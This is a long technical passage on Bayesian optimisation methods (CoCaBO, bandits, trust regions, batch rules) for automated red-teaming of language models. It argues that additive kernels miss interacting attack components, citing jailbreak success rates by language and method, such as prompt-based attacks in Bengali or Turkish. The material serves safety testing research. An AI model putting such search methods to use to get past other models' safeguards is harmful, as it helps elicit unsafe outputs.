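The next test is the candidate with the highest acquisition value. The tester can find it by scoring all 3.3 million candidates in the running example, but this becomes infeasible with many more components. Ten components with eight values each would give 107 billion candidates.

In a space that large the program has to search, and it can get stuck. Suppose framing a has an acquisition value of 0.4 at temperature 0.2 and 0.9 at temperature 1.0, while framing a′ has 0.6 at 0.2 and 0.3 at 1.0. If the program starts from a′ at temperature 0.2, changing only the framing lowers the value to 0.4 and changing only the temperature lowers it to 0.3, so it has to change both at once to reach 0.9.

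Treating the categories as continuous and rounding the result can also miss the maximum. Daulton, Wan and colleagues give an example with one numerical and one binary input in *Bayesian Optimization over Discrete and Mixed Spaces via Probabilistic Reparameterization*. The highest point of the relaxed function lies between the binary input's two valid values, and rounding it gives a candidate with only 86% of the best acquisition value. The proven guarantees for rules such as the upper confidence bound assume that the tester finds the true maximum every time, so they may not hold when rounding misses it.

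### A bandit for the categories

CoCaBO, the method of Ru and colleagues, does not use the acquisition function to choose the categories at all. It uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among a fixed list of options (arms) and learns from the reward after each choice. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines. One round goes as follows:

1. Each component has its own bandit algorithm, or agent, which draws one value at random from its current probabilities. In the running example, five draws give a full set of categories h.
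2. With h fixed, the program looks for the numerical settings x that maximise the upper confidence bound, with β = 2. Only two numbers remain to optimise here, and both have gradients.
3. After the test, the score joins the data for the Gaussian process. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is also the reward for all five agents.

The shared reward coordinates the agents, but it also gives every agent the same credit, whether or not its component contributed to the result. This causes problems when a success depends on a combination of components, as the next section discusses.

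The agents run an algorithm called EXP3. Ngo, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *MOCA-HESP*, use it for a different choice, between ways of encoding categories as numbers, but they write out the formulas. Each of the N values of a component has a weight w, which starts at 1. The probability of drawing value k is

$$p_k = (1-\eta)\,\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\eta}{N},$$

where η, between 0 and 1, is the share of draws that ignore the weights. If value k earns reward r, its weight changes to

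$$w_k \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\cdot\frac{r}{p_k}\Big),$$

and the other weights stay the same. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that an agent rarely tries some values.

EXP3 learns slowly. With eight framings and η = 0.2, each framing starts with a probability of 12.5%. A reward of 1 multiplies the chosen framing's weight by e^0.2, or 1.22, and raises its probability to 14.4%. Even if that framing always earned 1 and the others always earned 0, EXP3 would take roughly 80 tests to give it half of the total weight.

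Ru and colleagues accept this because EXP3 makes few assumptions about the rewards. Most bandit algorithms assume that an option's average reward stays constant. In CoCaBO it changes as the numerical settings improve during the search, so a framing that scored badly at first may do better later.

They also give a guarantee in terms of regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed choice minus the expected total reward of the algorithm. After T rounds with c components of N values each, the regrets of the agents add up to at most

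$$2.63\,c\,\sqrt{T N \log N}.$$

For the 450 tests that follow the 50 random ones, the bound is about 1,138, or 228 per agent. An agent can earn at most 450 over those tests, so the bound allows an average shortfall of about half a point per test. With fewer than about 115 tests, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret and so guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 0.1 would take about 11,500 tests.

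The bound is also weaker than it may seem, because it measures each agent's regret against the best single value of its own component, given the other agents' choices, and not against the best joint combination. If the target fails only for one framing combined with one language, and the agents have settled on a different framing and a different language, neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both then have zero regret, even though the search has found no failures.

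Wan, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Think Global and Act Local* that CoCaBO as a whole has no proof of convergence, although each of its two parts has one. They also object that a bandit must try every arm at least once, which is impossible with exponentially many combinations. That objection seems too strong, since the separate agents for each component have only 40 arms in total in the running example.

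A more serious weakness is that the agents do not use the Gaussian process's predictions. Even if an untested combination is predicted to be the most promising, the agents are no more likely to draw it. CoCaBO therefore uses its kernel only to choose the temperature and the share of unrelated text.

### Local and genetic search in a trust region

The alternative is to use the acquisition function to choose the categories too, and to search for its maximum within a limited area. Wan and colleagues' method, Casmopolitan, does this with a trust region around the best configuration found so far. For categories, the region's radius is a Hamming distance, the number of components on which two configurations differ. In the running example, a region of radius 1 contains 36 combinations, radius 2 contains 526, and radius 3 contains 3,956. The numerical settings have a separate region, a box around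 their best values.

The region also stops the search from constantly moving to unexplored areas. In a large space, most configurations are far from any test, so their predicted results are very uncertain, and an acquisition function that rewards uncertainty keeps choosing them. Because the region keeps tests near the best result, the model only has to be accurate there.

To choose a test, the program starts from a random configuration in the region and picks a random neighbour that differs in one component. It moves there if the acquisition value is higher. Then it takes one gradient step on the numerical settings. It alternates between these two kinds of step until neither improves the acquisition value. As described above, the search can get stuck when the framing and the temperature have to change together.

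The region grows after several improvements in a row and shrinks after a run of tests without one. When it falls below a minimum size, the search restarts elsewhere. Casmopolitan picks the new centre by fitting a second Gaussian process to the best configurations from earlier regions and maximising its upper confidence bound. Wan and colleagues prove that the search then approaches the global maximum as the number of restarts grows. The proof assumes that the model is accurate within the smallest regions, and a budget of 500 tests allows few restarts.

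The rule for resizing the region would not work with yes-or-no scores. The first judged failure scores 1, and no later score can be higher, so the region can only shrink from then on. A red-teamer would have to measure progress by the predicted mean or by averages over repeated tests.

A genetic algorithm can also search the region. It keeps a population of candidates, builds new ones by combining components of the best, changes some values at random, and repeats. *Framework and Benchmarks for Combinatorial and Mixed-variable Bayesian Optimization* (Dreczkowski, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar) uses a population of 100 and 500 iterations. The algorithm evaluates only the acquisition function, so it makes no calls to the target model. Because it can change several components at once, it has a better chance of escaping local optima.

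Ngo and colleagues replaced the box-shaped trust region with an ellipsoid that adapts its shape to the results, and their version of Casmopolitan beat the original on seven of nine problems.

### Probabilistic reparameterisation

Daulton and colleagues found a way to use gradients without leaving the valid configurations. Instead of choosing a framing, the program chooses a probability for each framing, and likewise for the other components. It then maximises the average acquisition value over random draws from these probabilities:

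$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p(h\mid\theta)}\big[\alpha(h,x)\big] = \sum_h p(h\mid\theta)\,\alpha(h,x).$$

Here θ contains all the probabilities and α is the acquisition function. The average changes smoothly with θ, so the program can increase it by gradient ascent. If two framings have acquisition values of 0.3 and 0.5, and θ is the probability of choosing the better one, the average is 0.3 + 0.2θ. The slope is 0.2, so gradient ascent raises θ to 1, which selects the better framing.

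This does not change the answer, because an average can never exceed its largest term. The average reaches the maximum only when all the probability is on configurations that maximise α, so a draw from the best θ is always a true maximiser and needs no rounding. The running example needs 40 probabilities and two numerical settings, the same number of inputs as one-hot encoding, but the program evaluates α only for configurations that the tester could run.

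The sum has 32,768 terms in the running example and far too many in larger spaces. Daulton and colleagues estimate it from 128 random draws. They estimate the slope from the same draws, using the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha(h,x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(h,x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(h\mid\theta)\big].$$

The climb can still end at a local maximum. In the example with two framings and two temperatures, the slope at temperature 0.2 still points towards a′. The method is certain to find the global maximum only as the number of starting points goes to infinity, though 20 starts gave good and stable results on a mixed test function.

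Daulton and colleagues tested the method on eight problems, with 20 repetitions each. One was a chemical reaction with three categorical variables and two numerical ones, a structure similar to the running example's. Reparameterisation, with or without a trust region, did best on seven of the problems and tied on the eighth. Some of the rival methods used other kernels, so not all of the advantage comes from the optimiser. In a more direct comparison, which put different optimisers inside the same kind of trust region, reparameterisation was best on six of seven problems. Reparameterisation takes a lot of computation, and they ran it on a graphics processor.

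### Choosing a batch

A tester who can send ten configurations to the target at once can run the remaining 450 tests in 45 rounds instead of 450. But the tester must choose all ten before seeing any of their scores. Taking the ten candidates with the highest acquisition values would often give ten near-copies, at temperatures 0.70, 0.71 and so on, and nine of them would add little information.

CoCaBO builds a batch in two stages. First, EXP3.M, a variant of EXP3 that makes several choices per round, picks a set of categories for each place in the batch. Some of these sets may be identical. CoCaBO then counts how often each set occurs and chooses that many different combinations of numerical settings for it. If it instead maximised the acquisition function separately for each place, identical sets would get identical numerical settings, and the tester would run the same configuration more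 than once.

Duplicates are rare at first. In the running example, the probability that at least two of ten sets are identical is about 0.14% if the draws are independent and all combinations are equally likely. Once every agent gives 80% of its probability to one value, about a third of the draws produce the combination of those values (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

CoCaBO chooses the numerical settings with a rule called the Kriging believer, which Ru and colleagues take from Ginsbourger, Le Riche and Carraro (2010). Kriging is another name for prediction with a Gaussian process. After choosing a configuration z* for the batch, the program adds it to the data with the predicted mean as a stand-in for its score. It then recomputes the acquisition function and chooses the next configuration. When the real scores arrive, they replace the stand-ins.

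The formulas for adding one observation show what this does. Let c(z, z*) be the covariance between the scores at z and z* given the data so far. A new score y at z* changes the mean and variance at z to

$$\mu(z) + \frac{c(z,z^*)}{s^2(z^*)+\tau^2}\,\big(y-\mu(z^*)\big), \qquad s^2(z) - \frac{c(z,z^*)^2}{s^2(z^*)+\tau^2}.$$

If y equals μ(z*), the bracket on the left is zero, so the mean stays the same everywhere. The variance falls wherever the covariance is not zero. It falls by the same amount as it will after the real test, because the variance formula does not contain the score.

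In the two-component example, the tester has run (a, b), which scored 1. Suppose the first configuration in the next batch is (a′, b′).

| Configuration | Predicted score, before and after | Variance before | Variance after believing (a′, b′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| (a, b′) | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| (a′, b) | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| (a′, b′) | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

The configuration (a, b′) shares a language with the believed configuration, so its variance falls from 0.77 to 0.55, which lowers its upper confidence bound.

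The rule can lead to sensible experiments. Suppose there are eight framings and eight languages, and the upper confidence bound with β = 2 chooses the whole batch. After the test of (a, b), 14 combinations tie for the highest bound, at 2.21. Seven share its framing and seven share its language. If the first test in the batch keeps the framing, the bound falls to 2.11 for the others that keep it, but only to 2.14 for those that keep the language. The second test therefore keeps the language and changes the framing. Together the two tests help show which component caused the high score of (a, b).

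The Kriging believer cannot correct a wrong prediction until the batch is complete. Several alternatives exist, and categorical variables affect each one differently.

The **constant liar** rule gives every pending test the same invented score, such as the best or worst score so far. The variances are the same as with the Kriging believer, but the means change. An invented score of 1 for (a′, b′) raises the prediction for (a, b′) from 0.45 to 0.91, and a score of −1 lowers it to 0. A low score therefore spreads the batch out, while a high score keeps it together. With the overlap kernel, one low score reduces the predictions for every combination that shares a component with the pending test. In the running example that is nearly half of all combinations, which seems a lot to change based on an invented score.

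**Local penalisation** lowers the acquisition function in a ball around each pending test. The ball's radius depends on an assumed limit on how fast the objective can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. Ru and colleagues chose the Kriging believer partly to avoid this assumption. Local penalisation does not suit categorical variables well. If changing one component can take the probability of failure from 0 to 1, the ball has a radius of at most one mismatch and generally contains only the pending combination.

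**Batch Thompson sampling.** For each place in the batch, the tester draws a separate function from the posterior distribution and tests the candidate where that function is highest. This requires no invented scores, and the batch is varied as long as the model is uncertain. The same candidate can still appear more than once. In the earlier example with two candidates, where a single draw selects A with probability 77%, a batch of two tests A twice with probability 59%. Repeats are less wasteful in red-teaming than in most applications because the scores are noisy.

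A **determinantal point process** is a probability distribution over sets in which a set's probability is proportional to the determinant of its covariance matrix. For two configurations, the determinant is the product of their variances minus the square of their covariance, so pairs with strongly correlated scores are unlikely. After the test of (a, b), two configurations that keep framing a and each use a different new language have a determinant of 0.52. Two that share nothing with the test or with each other have a determinant of 1, so they are nearly twice as likely. The determinant doesn't depend on the predicted scores, so the tester has to apply it to a shortlist of promising candidates or weight it by those scores.

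All these rules make the tests *within* a batch different from one another, but they do not ensure that the failures found over the whole search are different. For the target that fails whenever one framing, language and output format occur together, ten tests that share those three values and vary the topic and the conversation type can form an acceptable batch with ten failures, but a developer would learn of only one weakness. The Kriging believer also has no lasting effect on variety, since the real scores replace the invented ones after each batch. By contrast, the penalty that Lee and colleagues subtract for resemblance to earlier failures compares the text of a test with those of all the failures found so far in the search. A later section describes how they combine it with batches.

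### Results for CoCaBO

Ru and colleagues compared CoCaBO with four other methods: Bayesian optimisation with one-hot encoding, EXP3BO with its separate models, and two methods without Gaussian processes, SMAC (based on random forests) and TPE (based on density estimates). They ran the methods on the Func and Ackley functions and on three machine-learning tuning tasks. Every method except EXP3BO started with 24 random tests.

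In the sequential experiments, each method ran for 200 iterations, with 20 repetitions on the synthetic functions and 10 on the tuning tasks. CoCaBO did best on almost all of these problems. The versions that mix the sum and the product of the kernels were the most reliable. TPE was competitive on problems with 15 or 16 combinations of categories but did clearly worse on those with 60 or more.

The batch experiments used 80 rounds of four tests and were repeated 20 times. They left out TPE because its software had no suitable batch mode. CoCaBO again did well, and the mixed kernels again performed best. The pure product kernel did better than before on two tuning tasks with only two or three values per variable. Ru and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of tests, which makes it more common for two configurations to share a category.

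Most of these problems are much smaller than a red-teaming search. The three tuning tasks have 16, 8 and 243 combinations of categories, so 200 tests can cover a large part of the space. Only the Ackley function with five categorical variables is larger than the running example.

The experiments also cannot show which part of CoCaBO produced its results. The version with one-hot encoding uses a different kernel and also chooses categories differently, by optimising over the relaxed space and rounding the result. CoCaBO could have won because of its kernel, its bandit, or the poor performance of rounding.

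### Separating the kernel from the optimiser

Dreczkowski and colleagues built a software library that lets users combine any compatible model, acquisition optimiser and trust-region setting. They ran 48 combinations on six purely categorical tasks and 24 on four mixed ones, with 200 tests per run and 15 random seeds.

On the mixed tasks, CoCaBO's optimiser (a bandit for the categories and gradient steps for the numbers) did significantly worse on average than the other three: local search with gradient steps, simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm. Those three did not differ significantly by the end of the runs. Trust regions helped consistently on both kinds of task. One of the two best new methods for mixed spaces combined CoCaBO's type of kernel with a genetic algorithm and a trust region, so the kernel can do well with a different optimiser.

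*Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models* (Doumont, Moss and Hennig, 2026) tested this more directly by keeping the overlap kernel and replacing the bandit with a search that exploits the kernel's structure. Under the overlap kernel, a configuration's score is a sum of weights, one for each category value it contains. Thompson sampling therefore only has to draw the weights and choose the value with the largest weight for each component. With the numerical settings fixed, the running example would need 40 weights instead of a covariance matrix with a billion entries.

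The upper confidence bound is harder to maximise because the standard deviation is not a sum over components. But the standard deviation is a convex function of the category indicators, and its tangent is a sum over components. The program replaces the standard deviation with its tangent at the current configuration, picks the best value for each component, and repeats. Because the tangent lies on or below the standard deviation, the acquisition value never falls from one step to the next. Expected improvement works in almost the same way. Within a trust region of radius r, the program makes only the r changes that gain the most.

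Doumont and colleagues compared methods on five categorical problems with 25 to 125 variables, using 200 tests and 20 seeds. With expected improvement or the upper confidence bound, their method clearly beat CoCaBO and came close to the best existing method, a Gaussian process with one-hot encoding and a genetic algorithm. One-hot encoding did poorly in the experiments of Ru and colleagues, but rounding may have been much of the problem there. A genetic algorithm needs no rounding because it proposes only valid configurations.

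In a further experiment, they changed only the optimiser, keeping their model and expected improvement. A genetic algorithm reached the same final values but took 10 to 20 times as long. With a bandit, performance fell to the level of CoCaBO. This is good evidence that the bandit, not the overlap kernel, held CoCaBO back on these problems.

The one clear exception was a problem called LABS, in which the score of a sequence of 50 binary values stays the same if every value flips. Since each sequence has the same score as its flipped version, no single variable affects the score on average, and a model that sums a separate weight for each variable can capture almost nothing about the function. Thompson sampling did about as badly as random search, and simple hill climbing without any model beat every version of the new method.

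These experiments did not include numerical settings, batches or problems with fewer than ten variables, and four of the five problems had only binary variables. The running example differs on all of these points. The mixed tasks of Dreczkowski and colleagues are closer to it, and their results are also evidence against the bandit, but two of the four tasks have 50 binary variables and few others.

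Doumont and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that the acquisition optimiser strongly affects performance, while Dreczkowski and colleagues put more emphasis on trust regions and model fit in their own account of it. The benchmark data suggest that a better model helps more when the optimiser makes good use of its predictions. Dreczkowski and colleagues ranked five kernels by how well each predicted held-out scores and by how well the search performed with it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.27 for exhaustive local search without a trust region and 0.70 for a genetic algorithm with one. In the running example, the tester can score every candidate on the grid, so the quality of the choices depends mainly on the model.

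## Why sharing fails when attack components interact

The overlap kernel can learn from few tests because it assumes that each attack component adds its own amount to the score, whatever the other components are. When components interact, this assumption leads to confident but wrong predictions for untested combinations.

Take two framings, a and a′, and two languages, b and b′, and keep the other components and the numerical settings fixed. The interaction contrast is

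$$C = f(a,b) - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a',b').$$

The first two terms give the gain from replacing framing a′ with a in language b, and the last two subtract the gain from the same replacement in language b′. If C is 0, changing the framing has the same effect in both languages, and main effects explain all four scores. If C is positive, a and b work better together than expected from their separate effects, and if it is negative, they work worse.

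### A proof that the kernel excludes interactions

At fixed numerical settings x, the numerical kernel takes a single value, v = k_x(x, x). The CoCaBO kernel between any two of the four configurations is then

$$(1-\lambda)\,v + (1-\lambda+\lambda v)\,k_h(h,h'),$$

which is a constant plus a multiple of the overlap kernel. To find the variance of C, multiply the covariance of each pair of configurations by their two weights, and add up the results. The weights are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and every part of the kernel contributes 0:

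- The constant contributes itself times the square of the sum of the weights, and the weights sum to 0.
- The other components, such as topic, have the same value in all four configurations. Their indicators always equal 1, so they act as constants too.
- The indicator for framing contributes the squared sum of the weights for a, plus the squared sum of the weights for a′. Each framing appears once with +1 and once with −1, so both sums are 0.
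- The indicator for language contributes 0 for the same reason.

The variance of C is therefore 0 for every λ. Its mean is m − m − m + m = 0, so C is 0 with probability one. Data cannot change this, because conditioning never increases the variance of a Gaussian process. An interaction among three components is the difference between two such contrasts, so it is also 0 under this kernel.

The proof depends only on the kernel having a separate term for each component. The weights for each framing still cancel if the tester replaces the indicators with learned correlations or latent variables but keeps adding up the components. A more flexible kernel *within* each component therefore doesn't help.

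Interactions with the numerical settings are different. If temperature takes the place of language in the contrast, with values x and x′, the variance is

$$\frac{4\lambda\sigma^2}{c}\,\big(v - k_x(x,x')\big).$$

With five components, λ = 0.5, both variances equal to 1 and two temperatures far apart, this is 0.4. Ru and colleagues correctly describe their kernel as capturing complex interactions between the continuous and categorical inputs, but it does not capture interactions between one categorical input and another.

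Doumont and colleagues show that a Gaussian process with the overlap kernel is the same model as Bayesian linear regression on one-hot features, which has no terms for pairs of categories. In the running example, the model has 40 weights, but adding a constant to every framing's weight and subtracting it from every language's weight changes no prediction. Because of such redundancies, only 36 independent numbers (one overall level and seven differences per component) determine the scores of all 32,768 combinations at a given numerical setting. *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026) ranks additive kernels by the highest order of interaction they contain, and by that measure the overlap kernel has order one.

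### Two components that work only together

Suppose an attack with the ordinary framing a′ and the ordinary language b′ scores 0.05. Changing only the framing to a, or only the language to b, leaves the score at 0.05, but changing both raises it to 0.60. The contrast is 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55.

The tester has measured the three low scores exactly. The prior mean is 0, and the prior variance is 1. Since the model fixes C at 0, it must predict

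$$f(a,b) = 0.05 + 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.05,$$

with a variance of 0. Expected improvement is then 0. The upper confidence bound is 0.05 for every β, and every function that Thompson sampling draws has the value 0.05 there. None of the three acquisition functions gives the tester a reason to run the fourth test.

Durrande, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2011), in *Additive Kernels for Gaussian Process Modeling*, found the same effect with numerical inputs, where the values at three corners of a rectangle determine the value at the fourth. *Additive Covariance Kernels for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Modeling* (2011) gives the calculation. If the tester measures all four corners, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and Durrande and colleagues suggest removing points from the design as one remedy. This saves money when an expensive simulator really is additive, but in red-teaming it would remove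 the test that could reveal the interaction.

Noise helps a little. With a noise variance of 0.1, the prediction for the fourth combination is 0.04 and its variance is 0.23. The table compares this combination with the other untested ones when there are eight framings and eight languages.

| Untested combinations | Number | Predicted score | Variance | Upper confidence bound, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
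| New framing and new language | 36 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| a with a new language, or b with a new framing | 12 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| a′ with a new language, or b′ with a new framing | 12 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| a with b | 1 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The successful combination ranks last of 61. Its remaining variance reflects only uncertainty about the main effects, so the variance falls as the tester learns more about framing a and language b in *other* combinations. Running each of the three original tests ten times, for example, reduces it to 0.03.

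Testing the fourth combination does not fully solve the problem either. Once the tester has all four scores, adding a tiny noise variance makes the matrix invertible, but the closest additive fit spreads the contrast evenly, so each prediction differs from the measured score by 0.55 / 4 ≈ 0.14. The model predicts 0.46 for the combination that scored 0.60, 0.19 for the two that share one component with it, and −0.09 for the ordinary combination. *An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives a similar example with six points, in which each of two groups of three points determines the same untested value.

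When the noise variance is also estimated by maximum likelihood, the estimate includes variation caused by the interaction. Durrande and colleagues find this useful because a large noise estimate for an exact simulator is a sign that the function isn't additive. A language model's scores are noisy, so a large estimate could come from that noise or from the interaction.

Random testing would still give weak evidence of the successful pair. Averaged over eight languages, framing a scores 0.05 + 0.55 / 8 ≈ 0.12, while the other framings score 0.05. With unlimited balanced data, the model would predict 0.18 for the pair, which is much too low but still the highest of the 64 predictions. With 500 yes-or-no tests, the difference between framing a and the others is only about 1.6 standard errors. If a third component also has to match, the average for framing a falls to 0.06, almost the same as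 the other framings' 0.05.

### The bandit has the same weakness

CoCaBO chooses categories without using the acquisition function, so it can still test the fourth combination despite a variance of 0. But each of its bandit agents learns only from the average reward for each value of its own component, which hides interactions between components.

Suppose each of c components has N values, one combination earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. While the agents still choose uniformly, an agent that picks the right value is rewarded only if the other c − 1 agents also pick theirs. The average reward of the right value is therefore

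$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{c-1} = N^{-(c-1)}.$$

With eight values per component, this is 1/8 for two components, 1/64 for three and 1/4,096 for five.

In the running example with three matching components, the 450 tests after the random ones contain 0.88 successes on average, and there is a 42% chance that they contain none. Even a success has little effect, because EXP3 learns slowly. With η = 0.2, one success raises the chance that all three agents choose correctly on the next test only from 1 in 512 to 1 in 336.

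The averages can also favour the wrong choice. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 3 if both choose A, but an agent that chooses A alone loses 6. For each agent, A looks worse than the alternatives unless the other agent chooses it at least 40% of the time. Agents that start by choosing uniformly therefore move away from the best joint choice. The same can happen in red-teaming if a component lowers the score in most combinations but raises it sharply in one.

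Some learning systems other than bandits have the same difficulty. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested neural networks on a game that pays a high reward only if every agent picks the same particular action. Most of the networks that built the value of a joint action from smaller parts ranked the mediocre actions correctly but misjudged the best one, and one network gave it a large negative value. A single network for all joint actions did no better, because there were too many joint actions to learn in the available training time.

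Ru and colleagues illustrate their bandits on Func-2C, where the agents settle on the best value of both categorical variables within 200 tests. With the numerical inputs fixed, Func-2C is additive in those two variables, so the best value of one does not depend on the other. The example therefore doesn't test whether the agents can coordinate.

### Batches spread the false certainty

The Kriging believer uses the model's predictions in place of pending scores. Ru and colleagues write that it will "fully trust" these predictions while it builds a batch. With an additive kernel, the method can therefore rule out a combination before any of the relevant scores arrive.

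Suppose the tester has run only the ordinary combination (a′, b′), and the batch already contains (a, b′) and (a′, b). The variance of the score at (a, b) changes as follows:

| Tests the model has taken into account | Variance without noise | Variance with noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (a′, b′), run | 1 | 1 |
| plus (a, b′), pending | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| plus (a′, b), pending | 0 | 0.23 |

If scores are exact, (a, b) is now the least attractive choice for the next test in the batch, although no test has yet used framing a or language b. One starting combination and the 35 that each change one of its components are enough to determine all 36 numbers in the model. Four batches of ten could therefore reduce the variance of all 32,768 combinations to 0 at a given numerical setting before any of their scores come back.

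Batch methods have a correction for overconfidence, but it addresses a different error. *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (2020) notes that when the variance shrinks without new scores to update the mean, the upper confidence bound may no longer be a valid upper bound. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) calculates how much wider the intervals must be from how much information the pending tests could give about any one score. In the noisy example, the standard deviation at (a, b) has fallen from 1 to 0.47, so the interval must be 2.1 times as wide.

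Widening the interval compensates for the missing scores, but not for the missing interaction. Once the three real scores have been observed and the variance is 0, multiplying it to widen the interval has no effect.

The false certainty does more damage in methods that choose categories with the acquisition function than in CoCaBO, whose agents ignore the variance.

### Attack methods in ten languages

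How much this matters depends on how strongly real attack components interact. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested two components, attack method and language, in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They sent six models harmful requests in ten languages, once plainly and once with each of two attack methods. The logic-based method restates the request in formal logic, and the prompt-based method adds instructions meant to prevent a refusal. GPT-4o judged the responses.

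The table shows the share of unsafe responses to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The additive prediction is the method's rate in English plus the difference between the two plain rates.

| Target model, method and language | Plain, English | Plain, other language | Method, English | Additive prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt-based, Bengali | 4% | 8% | 15% | 19% | 82% |
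| GPT-4o, logic-based, Bengali | 4% | 8% | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt-based, Turkish | 6% | 5% | 0% | −1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic-based, Bengali | 6% | 54% | 74% | 122% | 30.5% |

The Claude row closely resembles the worked example. Neither the method nor the language has any effect alone, but together they succeed on 44% of requests. A tester who tried the prompt-based method in English and saw no unsafe responses to 200 requests would probably have dropped it. For GPT-4o, the prompt-based method interacts strongly with Bengali, while the logic-based method hardly interacts with it. An additive model would therefore be accurate for the logic-based method but off by 63 percentage points for the prompt-based method.

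These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since with 200 requests per cell the standard error of a contrast is at most about 7 points. Large gaps also appear on AdvBench, a second collection of 520 requests. For GPT-4o with the prompt-based method in Bengali, the additive prediction is 12% and the observed rate is 92.5%. For Claude in Turkish, the prediction is below 1% and the observed rate is 51%. The GPT-4o gap on HarmBench remains when effects are added on the log-odds scale instead of as percentages, which gives a prediction of 27%, still far below the observed 82%.

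These rows are striking examples, but large interactions are common in the full HarmBench results. Comparing each method with plain requests, and each of the other nine languages with English, gives 108 contrasts across the six models. Of these, 48 are at least 20 points. The combination did better than the additive prediction in 13 of them and worse in 35. Thirteen of those 35 involve the prompt-based method on three open models, where it already produced unsafe responses to at least 94.5% of requests in English, so no language could add much.

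The GPT-4o results also show that an additive model can miss the best combination even when it has all the data. Ten languages and three conditions (plain, logic-based and prompt-based) give 30 combinations. The prompt-based method in Bengali has the highest rate, at 82%. An additive model fitted by least squares to all 30 rates predicts 49% for this combination and ranks it tenth. It ranks the logic-based method in Bengali first, with a prediction of 79% against an observed 63%.

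A bandit would face the same problem. Averaged over the ten languages, the logic-based method has a rate of 58% and the prompt-based one 28%. Bengali would have to appear in about 65% of the method agent's tests before the prompt-based method looked better. Finding the best combination therefore depends on the language agent settling on Bengali before the method agent stops choosing the prompt-based method.

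Atil and colleagues ran each test only at temperature 0. Native speakers checked 100 responses per language, except in Swahili, for which the team had not found an annotator. The study covers only two attack methods, chosen because they were distinct. More routine components, such as topic and output format, might interact less.

### Components that cancel each other

The Llama row in the table shows a negative interaction. Bengali alone raises the unsafe rate from 6% to 54%, and the logic-based method alone raises it to 74%, but together they raise it to only 30.5%. In eight cases across four open models, the logic-based method produced fewer unsafe responses in a low-resource language (one with little training text) than the plain request did. Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret unusual requests more accurately in languages with more training text. They also counted invalid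 responses separately from unsafe ones, so some of the low rates may reflect confused output rather than refusals.

A search recovers more easily from this overestimate than from the underestimate in the worked example. An additive model predicts an impossible 122% for the combination, so the tester soon tries it and finds that it is worse. When the prediction is too low, as for Claude in Turkish, nothing prompts the tester to try the combination.

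But the correction distorts other predictions. With all four Llama rates in the data, the closest additive fit is 53% for the two components together, 51% for the method alone, 31% for Bengali alone and 29% for neither. The model now ranks the combination above the method alone, although the method alone actually ranks first and the combination third.

In the extreme case, cancellation leaves no main effects. Suppose a and b each raise the score by the same amount alone, but using both returns it to its original level. Averaged over the four combinations of a and b, adding either one makes no difference to the score. The LABS problem, on which additive Thompson sampling failed, also has no main effects.

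### Components that exist only when another is chosen

Some settings apply only in certain configurations. For example, a single-message conversation has no escalation pace. Ru and colleagues designed CoCaBO for continuous inputs that are not specific to a category, so the tester has to enter a placeholder value for the pace.

A component that matters only when another component activates it always interacts with that other component. Suppose a multi-turn attack succeeds at a slow pace and fails at a fast one. A single message has no pace, so changing the placeholder value for pace has no effect. The effect of pace is therefore large for multi-turn attacks and 0 for single messages, so the interaction contrast, which is the difference between the two effects, cannot be 0.

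Two single-message tests that differ only in their placeholder for pace are the same test, but if pace is a sixth categorical component, the overlap kernel gives them a correlation of 5/6 instead of 1. The model therefore learns less from each than it should. The single-message tests also count as evidence that pace doesn't matter, which lowers its estimated effect in longer conversations.

### Categories that look alike but act differently

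Unlike the overlap kernel, a kernel that groups languages can fail even if no components interact, because it may put the wrong languages together.

With the prompt-based method on GPT-4o, unsafe rates vary widely among three languages that Atil and colleagues classify as low-resource: 82% for Bengali, 38.5% for Telugu and 37.5% for Swahili. A tester who started with Telugu and used a kernel that groups languages by resource level would greatly underestimate the rate for Bengali. High-resource languages also differ, with rates of 32.5% for Chinese and 7.5% for Spanish.

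Estimating the groups from scores is safer than using labels, but the groups then depend on which tests supplied the scores. All ten languages have rates between 3% and 8% for plain requests on GPT-4o, so they would seem to belong in one group. The similarity between two languages can also change with the method. Averaged over the six models, English is the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for the logic-based method. Telugu is the third least safe for plain requests and the safest for both attack methods. No single grouping can be right in all three conditions, so this failure often occurs together with an interaction.

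### Combined attacks that nearly add up

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, studied combinations of attacks more directly. Their system uses language models to choose attacks from a library and keeps a memory of how often each combination has succeeded. They took the ten best combinations from this memory and retested each on HarmBench against Llama 3.1 70B.

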